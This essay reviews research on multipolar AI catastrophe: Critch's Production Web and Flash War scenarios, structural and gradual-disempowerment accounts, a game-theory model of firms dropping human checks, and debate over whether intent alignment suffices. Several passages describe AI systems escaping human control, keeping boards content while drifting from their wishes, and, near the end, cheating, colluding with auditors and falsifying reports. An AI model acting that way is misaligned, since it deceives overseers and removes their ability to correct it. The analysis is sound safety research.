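In the first version of Critch's main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build software that advises managers. The software analyses a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can manage their staff directly and settle disputes between colleagues. Companies that keep human managers begin to fall behind, so they automate management too, some of them up to the chief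 executive.

The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and over time they form a small economy of their own. It covers materials, property, construction, utilities and a new kind of factory where robots can build almost anything, so its members need less and less from anyone outside. Critch calls this group the production web. One member then develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, machines replace the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

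At this stage people have plenty of very cheap goods but are losing track of how the companies operate. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Nobody can make a good case against the companies in court, because courts judge antitrust cases by whether consumers benefit, and they clearly do.

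Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests. By then people rely on them for basic needs, and their facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer need human goodwill to produce. They use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans can't survive.

Critch tells the story four times with different details.

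| Version | What changes | Why people fail to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, management first | Software replaces managers, then engineers | The companies stop using banks, and regulators lose the records |
| 1b, engineering first | Software replaces engineers, then managers | As in 1a |
| 1c, banks adapt | Some banks automate and keep up; regulators demand detailed reports | Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance; a shutdown would mean civil war |
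| 1d, a fast version | Trading programs that run themselves spread within months | Most people are delighted with the results, and governments react slowly |

Version 1d begins when a fictional company releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that make and carry out deals under rules written into their code. Five are running after a month and dozens after two. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One starts a scheme to give people free solar-powered houses. The scheme employs about 100,000 carpenters until robots replace them, and by the end of the year it is building 100,000 houses a day. In the second year, three of the organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that each produce five more factories a day.

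The competitive pressure to produce is the same in all four versions. People gradually give up control and eventually lose the resources they need to live. The outcome is much the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether the banks collapse or modernise. For example, speeding up the banks to prevent version 1a would lead to version 1c.

Critch uses the four versions to show that the story's outcome does not depend on one unlucky detail, but they do not count as four pieces of evidence, since he wrote them all to end alike. A LessWrong reviewer considered the post among the most important on its subject but thought nearly every scenario relied on the weak assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate. The reviewer expected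 that more work on the scenarios could resolve most of these problems.

Version 1d is also a poor example of a disaster with no agent to blame. In it, armed drones visit several heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons, which is hard to attribute to market structure. Even in the slower versions, the companies' real objectives are opaque products of early training, and critics have replied that such systems are misaligned.

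### The Flash War

In the post's other main story, two countries each build AI systems to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically, with everything it has, if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In the other version, human officers read the system's reports and have public orders to retaliate in the same way. The war still happens because the officers follow those orders based on the same false information.

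Critch accepts that this could be called an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But a faulty detector can destroy humanity only because both countries have promised to answer an attack with annihilation. The process common to both versions is deterring major threats with major threats. In the Production Web, the companies' software works well by commercial standards, whereas here a machine breaks. The Flash War therefore illustrates how a dangerous arrangement can turn an ordinary fault into extinction, but it isn't an example of extinction with every machine in working order.

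### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch compares two ways of explaining the Production Web. In the agent-focused explanation, the combined behaviour of many agents destroyed humanity, and each contributed significantly although none was primarily responsible. The natural remedy is to ensure that all the agents have strong enough preferences against pushing humans aside or killing them. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure led to processes that gradually removed humans from control and eventually drove them extinct. The remedy is then to reduce that pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of doing business.

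Critch thinks these explanations are compatible, just as chemistry and biology are compatible descriptions of the human body. A doctor can describe an infection as a set of chemical reactions or as a population of bacteria, and each description may lead to a treatment that the other would not. He calls the remedies from both explanations valuable and "arguably necessary".

The comparison is a good argument that both explanations can be true at once, but it gives less support to the claim that both remedies are needed, since one good treatment is sometimes enough. If every company's system refused to deplete the oxygen, competition among the companies might be harmless. Critch also admits that nobody has worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, or what would convince the people in it that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

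A robust process probably has a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects disturbances. A thermostat, for example, turns up the heating when an open window cools the room, and it makes no difference which radiator supplies the warmth. Competition can work similarly. When one company slows down to consult its staff, faster companies take its customers, and production speeds up again. An analyst who finds such a loop can predict that machines will replace people without knowing which jobs will go first, and can look for ways to weaken the loop.

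Some loops are worth strengthening. Critch endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal to have organisations compete to find regulatory solutions to AI risks, because regulation might then keep pace with the technology. He also admires high-reliability organisations, which social scientists have studied for decades, for routines that keep people safe whoever is on duty.

Part of this thinking comes from sociology. Sociologists use "field" for a social arena in which they explain people's motives and conduct by the structure around them rather than by free choice or chance. Critch had recently learned of the idea and linked it to his own. In his account, mechanisms, the rules by which agents interact, produce fields, and fields produce RAAPs. He therefore sees preventing harmful processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules, such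 as those of an auction, under which self-interested participants bring about a desired result. Critch takes the explanation by structure from the sociotechnical side, but has little to say about who holds power inside the structure or who gains from it.

He expressed his wish to bring researchers together most plainly in a complaint. He wrote that people in the humanities and social sciences were finding and publicising most of the risks from agent-agnostic processes, while those who knew how to build AI systems paid them too little attention. He was worried because hardly anyone who thought technically about AI and extinction also thought technically about agent-agnostic processes.

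Many researchers worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several programs in a shared environment and examines how alliances, languages and the overuse of common resources emerge among them. Critch singled out as encouraging "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", a paper that the governance researcher Allan Dafoe wrote with DeepMind specialists in this kind of training. Joel Leibo, one of its main contributors, was not on DeepMind's safety team. Critch also reported that Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* takes an agent-centric view, told him that a technological society as a whole has to learn what people prefer if it is to stay good for them.

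Critch gave no figures for either group, so his complaint rests on his own knowledge of the field. His proposal also seems too narrow to reconcile the two camps, because both of his groups consist of technical researchers. Someone who studies how a language model stereotypes Muslims, or which people a government's censorship software silences, belongs to neither group.

### Structural risk

Critch named several predecessors, the closest being Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse, where somebody applies a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how technology shapes the situation in which people make decisions. The term structural risk came from this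 argument. It means harm from the way many actors interact, which changing one person or one system would not have prevented.

One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the railways of 1914. On a prominent but disputed interpretation, tightly linked timetables forced European governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a world war. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

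They distinguish two directions of influence between AI and the structure around it. AI can change the structure, for instance by making it easier to locate a rival's nuclear submarines. A country that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. Structure, such as competitive pressure, can also change how people build AI. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision software, but investigators found that it had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had disabled the emergency braking because they worried that a jerky ride would compare badly with competitors' cars and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the project.

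*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats a central idea of structural risk as essentially the same as Critch's RAAP. Critch thought Zwetsloot and Dafoe put less emphasis than he did on the control loops that keep a harmful process going. Structural risk also covers much milder outcomes, such as monopolies and lost privacy.

The term, which Google DeepMind later adopted, has a vague boundary, because almost any accident has some structural causes. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah said that to him "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber case fits that description poorly, because the engineers themselves turned off the brakes, although competition explains why they did it.

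### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, directly connected the two camps' concerns using the idea that harms build on each other. In the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, which she calls decisive, a superintelligent system acts abruptly, and humanity dies or never recovers. On her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Ethics researchers already study this kind of smaller disruption.

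Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have ruined public debate, criminals can break into household devices, and governments of every kind spy on their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response, partly because nobody believes them after years of manipulation, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

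Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes by how the damage spreads. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligence with access to almost everything causes the disruption, and nothing restrains it as its power grows. In an accumulative one, many AI systems each disrupt only some parts of society. These disruptions interact and amplify each other, and each leaves society less able to recover from the next.

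She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that earlier civilisations were far less connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can now become a global one. This makes a worldwide disaster more credible, but it does not show that the disaster would be permanent, and most countries recovered from the pandemic.

If Kasirzadeh is right, social harms and existential risks should not be classified separately, as they were in the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. Surveillance and misinformation would matter even to an agent-centric researcher who cared only about survival. However, she does not say when ordinary harms become dangerous to civilisation, and without a threshold it is hard to test the hypothesis or decide which harms are urgent. Her scenario is also a less pure case than the Production Web of a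 disaster that nobody caused, because somebody planned the cyberattack.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, 2025) gives the most complete account of how people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. It applies the word "alignment" to societies as well as machines. An economy, a culture or a state is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. By this standard all three are fairly well aligned today, despite many failures. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because none of the three can function without human work and thought. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

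In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and can pay for it because they do useful work too. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers would have bought. Businesses that insist on close human oversight lose to those that don't. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, so employers need the machines even more.

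Culture has a similar safeguard. Harmful ideas have always spread, but those that badly damaged their community tended to disappear with it. An idea that AI systems can write, recommend and pass on to each other no longer depends on human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. People could then get other companies' models to behave the same way with a few lines of prompting.

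States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Some governments that live on oil revenue need them less and can be less responsive to them as a result. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have the same effect. Human soldiers and police can also refuse an order, and a government has to avoid antagonising the population they come from. Automated forces would remove both limits, and automated surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

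These systems can harm each other through the same connections that might let them correct each other, with the state restraining companies and public opinion restraining the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both policy and attitudes to smoking. Attempts at correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they rely on a state that no longer depends on them.

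Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder result, in which people are rich but make fewer and fewer of the decisions, and a worse one, in which they can't meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers could switch to better-paying customers and stop maintaining the supply chains that keep humans alive. GDP might grow throughout. None of this requires an AI system that seeks power, and each system might be following its instructions successfully.

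They propose measuring human influence, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also propose limiting what AI systems may own or decide, making democratic institutions faster, and studying "ecosystem alignment", their term for the alignment of a whole civilisation of people and machines. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them may lose ground to one that doesn't. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent the outcome.

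Kulveit and colleagues cite both Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and a later version of the Production Web. They also explain why centuries of economic competition have served people reasonably well, which Critch's post did not. Competitors needed human workers, customers and soldiers, they argue, and AI could remove that need. They quote Critch's personal guess from 2024 that humanity faces an additional 50 per cent chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control to AI, but they derive no probability of their own.

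*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests an intermediate stage. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who have AI assistants. If these human-AI teams win because they are efficient, even though their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while humans still do part of it.

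The four accounts overlap a good deal, but they disagree about how a disaster would happen and how bad it would be.

| | What brings the disaster on | Does AI have to replace most human work? | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Competition in the Production Web; a false alarm in the Flash War | In the Production Web | Their lives |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Incentives that push even sensible people towards risky choices | No | Anything from privacy to peace |
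| Kasirzadeh | A shock to a society that earlier harms have weakened | No | A civilisation that can recover |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Society's declining need for people, without any trigger | Largely | Influence, and possibly their lives |

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He would expect people to notice, disagree about what was happening, organise and fight back. He blames their reliance on systems analysis, which is poorly suited to explaining conflict and deliberate action. The spread of a technology has often provoked movements against it, which gives his criticism some support.

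The criticism is a little too sweeping. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would resist, and spend much of their paper explaining why strikes, votes and protests might lose their force. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. But neither they nor Kasirzadeh say how much resistance would be enough, or how early it would have to come. Nor does Critch in version 1c, in which some people demand a shutdown and governments decide that a shutdown would mean a civil war.

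### Two firms with perfectly obedient machines

All these scenarios are stories. A simple game is easier to check, and it is enough to prove that well-behaved agents can together produce a bad outcome.

Suppose two competing firms each have an AI system that does exactly what the firm's board wants. Each board must decide whether to keep human checks, in which employees review the system's decisions before they take effect. If both firms keep the checks, each earns 3. If only one firm drops them, it moves faster and takes its rival's customers, so it earns 4 and the rival earns 0. If both drop them, neither has an advantage, and their systems trade with each other so fast that the market becomes unstable, so each earns 1. In the table, the first number in each pair is firm A's payoff.

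| | Firm B keeps checks | Firm B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A drops checks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If firm B keeps its checks, firm A earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If firm B drops its checks, firm A earns 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. Firm A therefore earns more by dropping its checks whatever firm B does, and the same is true of firm B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms drop their checks and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both kept them.

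If either board handed the decision to its AI system, the system would also drop the checks, because it pursues the board's goals. Making the systems more obedient would not help, because they already obey perfectly.

*Institutional AI* (2026) states the problem generally. Let uᵢ be the payoff of player i. A set of choices a\* is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own choice, so that uᵢ(a\*) ≥ uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a\*₋ᵢ) for every player and every alternative a′ᵢ, where a\*₋ᵢ denotes the other players' choices. The social optimum a° is the set of choices with the highest total payoff. In the two-firm game, the total is 6 at the optimum and 2 at the equilibrium. The optimum is unstable because a firm gains 4 − 3 = 1 if it alone deviates.

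The gap can be arbitrarily large. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each human principal delegates to one machine. A machine's alignment is 1 if it has the same preferences as its principal, and its capability is 1 if it always makes the best available response to the others. The paper proves that even when every machine scores 1 on both, the principals can do arbitrarily badly in the game's only equilibrium. For example, if the 3s in the table were 100s and the 4s were 101s, each firm would still gain just one point by dropping its checks alone, but each would lose 99 points when they dropped them together.

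Sourbut and colleagues separate problems of control, between a principal and a machine, from problems of cooperation among the machines. In their introductory example, two self-driving cars both take the motorway and get in each other's way. The passengers would do better in total if one car took the coast road, but the passenger in that car would be slightly worse off. In the two-firm game, by contrast, both boards would prefer the outcome they fail to reach.

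The proof shows that even if every system is intent-aligned, the outcome may not be one the principals want. This result isn't specific to AI, since two loyal human managers in the same position would also drop the checks. The claim that AI makes the problem worse needs a separate argument, based for instance on how fast machines act or how hard it is to bring people back once they have gone.

The game also does not establish that real firms face these payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse a similar dilemma among AI companies that could save time by neglecting safety. They point out that the first company to release a product does not always have an advantage, and that customers, courts and regulators may punish a careless one. They say cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other, when all gain a lot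 from cooperating and lose a lot if everyone defects, and when each has little to lose by being the only one to cooperate and little to gain by being the only one to defect.

Trust does not help in the game as it stands, because a board does better by dropping the checks even when it is certain that its rival will keep them. But suppose that bad publicity reduced the payoff for dropping them alone from 4 to 2. A board would then keep its checks if it expected its rival to do the same, since 3 is better than 2, but would still drop them if it expected its rival to drop them, since 1 is better than 0. Both firms keeping the checks and both dropping them would then be stable outcomes, and which one they reached would depend on what they expected of each other.

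The game also does not allow binding agreements. If the firms could sign a contract with a penalty of more than one point for dropping the checks, each would do better to keep them whatever its rival did. If such a contract were available and the boards failed to agree on it, the result would be a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome that both like less than an agreement they could have made.

Repetition may help even without a contract. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each keeps its checks until the other drops them, then drops its own for good. A firm that defects gains one point this year and loses two in every later year, so a firm will keep its checks if it values each year's earnings at least a third as much as those of the year before. This requires that firms can see what their rivals are doing, and a firm that earns nothing for a year may not survive to retaliate.

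The machines' perfect obedience is also an assumption. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of the experiments it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

The game's largest omission is extinction. The worst outcome for either firm is earning nothing, and the table leaves out the public. To reach the end of the Production Web, one must also assume that the companies can supply each other without human help, that governments can't or won't stop them, and that they go on to destroy what people need to live. The game gives no reason to believe or doubt these empirical claims. In the Production Web, automation also makes nearly everyone richer at first, so the boards would not see the payoff of 1 in the corner of the table until it was too late to choose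 again.

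## Whether one-to-one alignment would prevent these failures

The machines in the two-firm game obey their boards by assumption, but it is less clear that the machines in Critch's stories obey anyone. When he posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in 2021, several alignment researchers commented that the companies in its stories do not serve their owners, and that ordinary intent alignment would have prevented the disaster. The main objectors were Christiano, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, and Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI.

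Critch did not set out his argument in numbered steps, but his stories and replies amount to this:

1. Companies will build AI systems that do roughly what their boards ask, because they have strong commercial reasons to.
2. Close human supervision slows a company down, so a company that relaxes it gains an advantage.
3. The boards would all prefer that everyone kept supervising, but they fail to agree on it.
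4. Each board therefore relaxes its supervision knowingly, and the systems drift away from what people want.
5. The drift continues until humans have lost control, and finally the resources that keep them alive.

Kosoy and Christiano doubted that a system could still be doing what its board asked at the end of this process. Christiano also thought companies would gain too little from neglecting human interests to make a difference. Shulman thought governments would reach the agreement that the boards could not.

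### Why the machines never tell the board

Kosoy objected that the management software and trading programs do not pursue their users' goals, so they are misaligned in the usual sense, however many of them there are. She accepted that a world with many systems raises its own technical problems. Systems loyal to different users might harm each other in ways that better design could prevent. A safe system might also have to compete with unsafe ones already in use, in which case it could not be much less capable than they are. She suspected that safe systems would simply need a head start. But she did not find these problems in the stories.

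Critch asked whether she had inferred misalignment from the bad outcome or could name a decision in which one system acted against its owner. The question was fair because the two-firm game shows that a bad outcome alone doesn't prove anything about the players.

Christiano pointed to several places where a loyal system would have acted differently. He asked why a company would aim to maximise production if its shareholders wanted something else. A loyal company, he argued, would also automate, trade and produce as fast as it could, but would then let its shareholders decide what to do with the proceeds. He also asked why a loyal automated chief executive would not explain to its worried directors what was happening, and why machines that can secure electricity for their factories make no similar effort to secure air for the people they work for when oxygen runs short.

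He saw two possible explanations. Loyal chief executives might have handed control to disloyal ones, but that would be the ordinary alignment problem again. Or the loyal ones might fear losing to rivals if they did anything for people. In that case he wanted to know exactly what they had to give up, since a company can gather resources as fast as its rivals and still ask its shareholders how to use them.

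These questions seriously weaken the story as Critch first told it. Christiano took the line about the companies' opaque objectives as a plain statement that they were misaligned. Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned", but he accepted "misaligned".

Another commenter doubted that companies are loyal to their shareholders even now. A shareholder may own stock in a company whose pollution makes her ill, or in two competitors, one of which profits by ruining the other. An AI that faithfully raised the company's share price would then harm her. Agent-centric researchers would recognise this as a badly chosen measure of what someone wants, a problem they already study. But companies and investors, not engineers, chose this measure long before they had AI, so a better training method would not necessarily replace it.

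### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch replied with a more detailed account of how an automated chief executive might go wrong. At first it meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to hold fewer. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they answer, in Critch's words, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but nobody arranges a general agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach. The machine follows its board's instructions throughout, including the one to consult less.

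In this account, alignment comes in degrees, and a board can give up some of it for speed. Christiano called Critch's AI chief executive a central example of misalignment. It keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they really want, which is what he would expect if alignment research made no progress. He did not think it was a borderline case for a machine to behave well only when someone can check, while knowing that its other actions will lead to that person's death.

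Critch and Christiano seem to have had different machines in mind. If the chief executive consults the directors less and, lacking information, builds a factory they would not have wanted, it is still aligned by Christiano's definition, like an assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. But if it knows that its factories are using up the air the directors breathe and keeps running them, less consultation can't explain its behavior, because a machine able to run an international company knows that people need to breathe.

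Critch could answer that one company's restraint would not keep the air breathable if its rivals continued. That is a real possibility, but an AI system aligned with its company would at least warn the board, press for a treaty and store oxygen for the shareholders. His account therefore explains how companies escape human control in the middle of the Production Web story better than it explains the story's ending.

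Another commenter suspected that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how hard the meetings would be. If a small team could hold one in a couple of days, a system that skipped them would start out only slightly misaligned. If each meeting took a large share of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description would be more accurate. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected the meetings to become much harder as systems grew more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

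Critch also had a numerical reason for distrusting a yes-or-no idea of alignment. One to the millionth power is still one, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If a system has a 0.9999 chance of serving its owner in a single decision, then 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ is its chance of doing so in a million decisions in a row. To have at least even odds of no failures, it would have to fail in fewer than about seven decisions in ten million.

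This calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that a single one is enough for disaster. On average, the system would fail 100 times in a million decisions, which a large company might survive, as companies survive the mistakes of human managers. If all the failures came from one shared flaw, they would tend to occur together, and the chance of no failures could be as high as 0.9999. The example shows that it is dangerous to round a number up to one, but it does not show that nearly aligned systems lead to catastrophe.

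Critch anticipated another reply, that a system close enough to being aligned might help people correct its remaining faults over time, and could therefore be called aligned. He doubted that many systems would be that close, and he thought whether a system was close enough would depend partly on how other people bargained. Neither he nor Christiano offered evidence on this point.

Small faults might also matter without a long series of decisions. Another comment gives an example in which two systems put a weight of 0.9 on human values and 0.1 on controlling resources. Their training has taught them to play Nash equilibria, and the only equilibrium is a ruthless contest for resources that makes the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter assumed this equilibrium rather than deriving it, and gave two reasons to doubt the example: a system that planned by predicting what people would approve of would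 not choose such a contest, and systems that bargained so badly would probably be poor at acquiring resources too.

### The price of human values

Suppose every AI system does what its owner wants, and companies differ only in their owners' goals. Some owners spend part of their wealth on human welfare, while others reinvest nearly everything. Critch feared that the second group would outcompete the first. Christiano thought this would happen so slowly that it hardly mattered. He imagined saving 95 per cent of his income in an economy where the average was 99 per cent. He estimated that his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold.

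He did not say how he had worked this out. In the simplest model, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. If the economy grows by a factor G, the less thrifty person's wealth grows by G^(0.95/0.99), and that person's share of the economy changes by the factor

G^(0.95/0.99 − 1) = 10,000^(−0.0404) ≈ 0.69.

The share therefore falls to about 69 per cent of its starting value, rather than to half. In a harsher model, the person gives up 5 per cent of total wealth every time the economy doubles, and everyone else gives up 1 per cent. The share then falls to about 58 per cent, which is closer to Christiano's figure. His conclusion holds in both models, because someone whose wealth has grown several thousandfold can easily pay for food and safety.

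But the result depends heavily on the gap in savings rates. Christiano noted that global savings rates were only about 25 per cent at the time. Under the first formula, someone who saved 25 per cent while the average was 99 per cent would see their share fall to about a thousandth of its original size, but they would still be about ten times richer than at the start.

Whether this would be a disaster depends on what people need the wealth for. Ten times as much money is plenty for food and heating if prices stay the same. But people who must defend themselves, or bid against machines for a fixed amount of land, need to keep a reasonable share of the total. Christiano pointed out that taxes usually move more than this from high savers to low savers, and that wars can take away far more. Both depend on who holds political and military power, so we can't judge from the saving rate alone whether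 people would be secure.

The formula also assumes that being ahead does not make an economy grow faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers the opposite case, where an economy's growth speeds up as its output increases, so that one country might outgrow the rest. It suggests that with the best possible technology, both mental work and physical infrastructure could double within weeks. The 10,000-fold growth in Christiano's example takes about 13 doublings. At 3 per cent a year, that would take about three centuries, but at three weeks per doubling it would take less than a year, leaving little time to correct a shift in power.

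Trade could weaken this effect. Forethought observes that when two countries trade extensively, growth depends on their combined economy rather than on either one alone. In the Production Web, though, the automated companies trade mainly with each other, so they might keep most of the benefit of their combined growth.

Critch's own explanation relied on imitation rather than saving. He described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency and power develops within one of them, and its methods make that culture stronger. The other culture copies the methods to keep up. The efficiency-focused groups in the two cultures then cooperate with each other more easily than the cultures do. He borrowed part of this from Wei Dai's suggestion that groups whose members share values can coordinate better than mixed groups.

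Christiano asked for a concrete example of such cooperation. An American manufacturer that gave its designs to Chinese competitors would lose out to an American manufacturer that sold them, so competition would not favour sharing. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But two companies loyal to human owners could make the same agreement, so this doesn't explain why the companies that ignored human values would win.

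### What loyal advisers would tell governments

Shulman objected to the claim that nobody would arrange an agreement. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. Their share of computing and AI was even larger. These powers had regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and had avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

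If intent alignment worked well enough that a government's AI advisers would not lie about a coming extermination, they would tell its leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was going to die. Within a country, the advisers could help stop a company or its products from overthrowing the government. Between countries, the leading powers would be few enough to bargain with each other, and they could slow down and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before the great powers could prevent it.

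Others asked why the companies' own systems would not do the same. One commenter expected automated chief executives to see the danger independently, propose a scheme to their boards and negotiate it with other companies. Kosoy thought that people with loyal systems could ask them to design the cooperative technology that Critch wanted humans to study. She argued that even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it thought others might do so too. She still thought the question needed much more research.

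A warning alone does not solve a prisoner's dilemma. Even if both boards in the two-firm game had perfect advisers who explained the payoffs, they would still drop their checks. Shulman's argument is more promising because governments can punish companies that drop their checks, and there are so few great powers that each one's restraint affects its own survival. In a world of a thousand equally powerful states, each could reasonably think that its own restraint would make no difference.

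*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) also treats the number of powers controlling AI as decisive. Its author was fairly confident that researchers could make AI systems follow the intentions of particular people, but feared what would happen once many people controlled such systems. Readers suggested solutions, but the author found none of them workable. However, the author concluded that humanity could survive if only a handful of governments controlled superintelligent systems.

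Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese culture would not compete to give up human control. Critch himself saw at least a 10 per cent chance this century that two or more cultures would each gradually lose control of their technology until humanity died out unintentionally. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover of the world at no more than about 3 per cent. He said both estimates had fallen a good deal over about three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments had begun to press for regulation.

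These numbers do not measure how much Critch and Shulman disagree, because Critch's 10 per cent can include cases where competition leads companies to release misaligned systems. Shulman thought that was the main way competition would cause a catastrophe. He also thought it quite possible that systems from several companies or countries would join a rebellion. Testing whether intent alignment is enough would require Critch's estimate of the chance of extinction if AI systems were already trying to do what their principals wanted.

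Shulman admitted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with loyal advisers, though he thought they probably would not. He expected that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would remove most of the danger. He thought the leaders' motives would resemble the fear of nuclear war rather than concern about the climate, because they would soon die themselves. But in much of the Production Web scenario, the danger is more like climate change, because it is gradual and most people are getting richer. The advisers would have to persuade governments to act years before anyone was dying.

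One commenter offered a version of the Flash War in which the AI advisers are the problem, even though they and their leaders do what they think is best at every step. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing them to be extremely competent. The systems are mostly intent-aligned but bad at bargaining. They commit themselves to instant retaliation, tell their leaders, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy. When something triggers the commitments, either the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene, or the leaders still believe that their systems are the best hope of winning.

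Shulman mainly objected that leaders would not irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting the risk of war. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see the systems do well in other areas and assume that they were also good at forecasting war. Competition might rush leaders into using the systems before testing them properly, and governments had relied on overconfident military bureaucracies in the past. If leaders did judge the systems correctly, it might be because researchers had already worked on cooperation between AI systems and built ways to test it.

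The systems in this version are aligned by Christiano's definition, so if the story is possible, intent alignment is not enough to prevent such a war. But the story requires systems that are impressive enough for leaders to trust them with nuclear weapons, yet so poor at strategy that they overlook the main danger. The leaders must also fail to notice this weakness. Better forecasting might prevent the war even if the two countries' interests stayed just as opposed.

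### The same catastrophe as an alignment failure

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published his own catastrophe story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He had written it a few months earlier and thought it similar to Critch's in many ways. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder and society handles AI more competently than he expected.

AI systems run factories, investments and weapons that people no longer understand, so people judge them by results. At first the systems cheat in small ways. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from the city look normal. Engineers respond by penalising any fraud discovered later and adding cameras, satellites and more audits.

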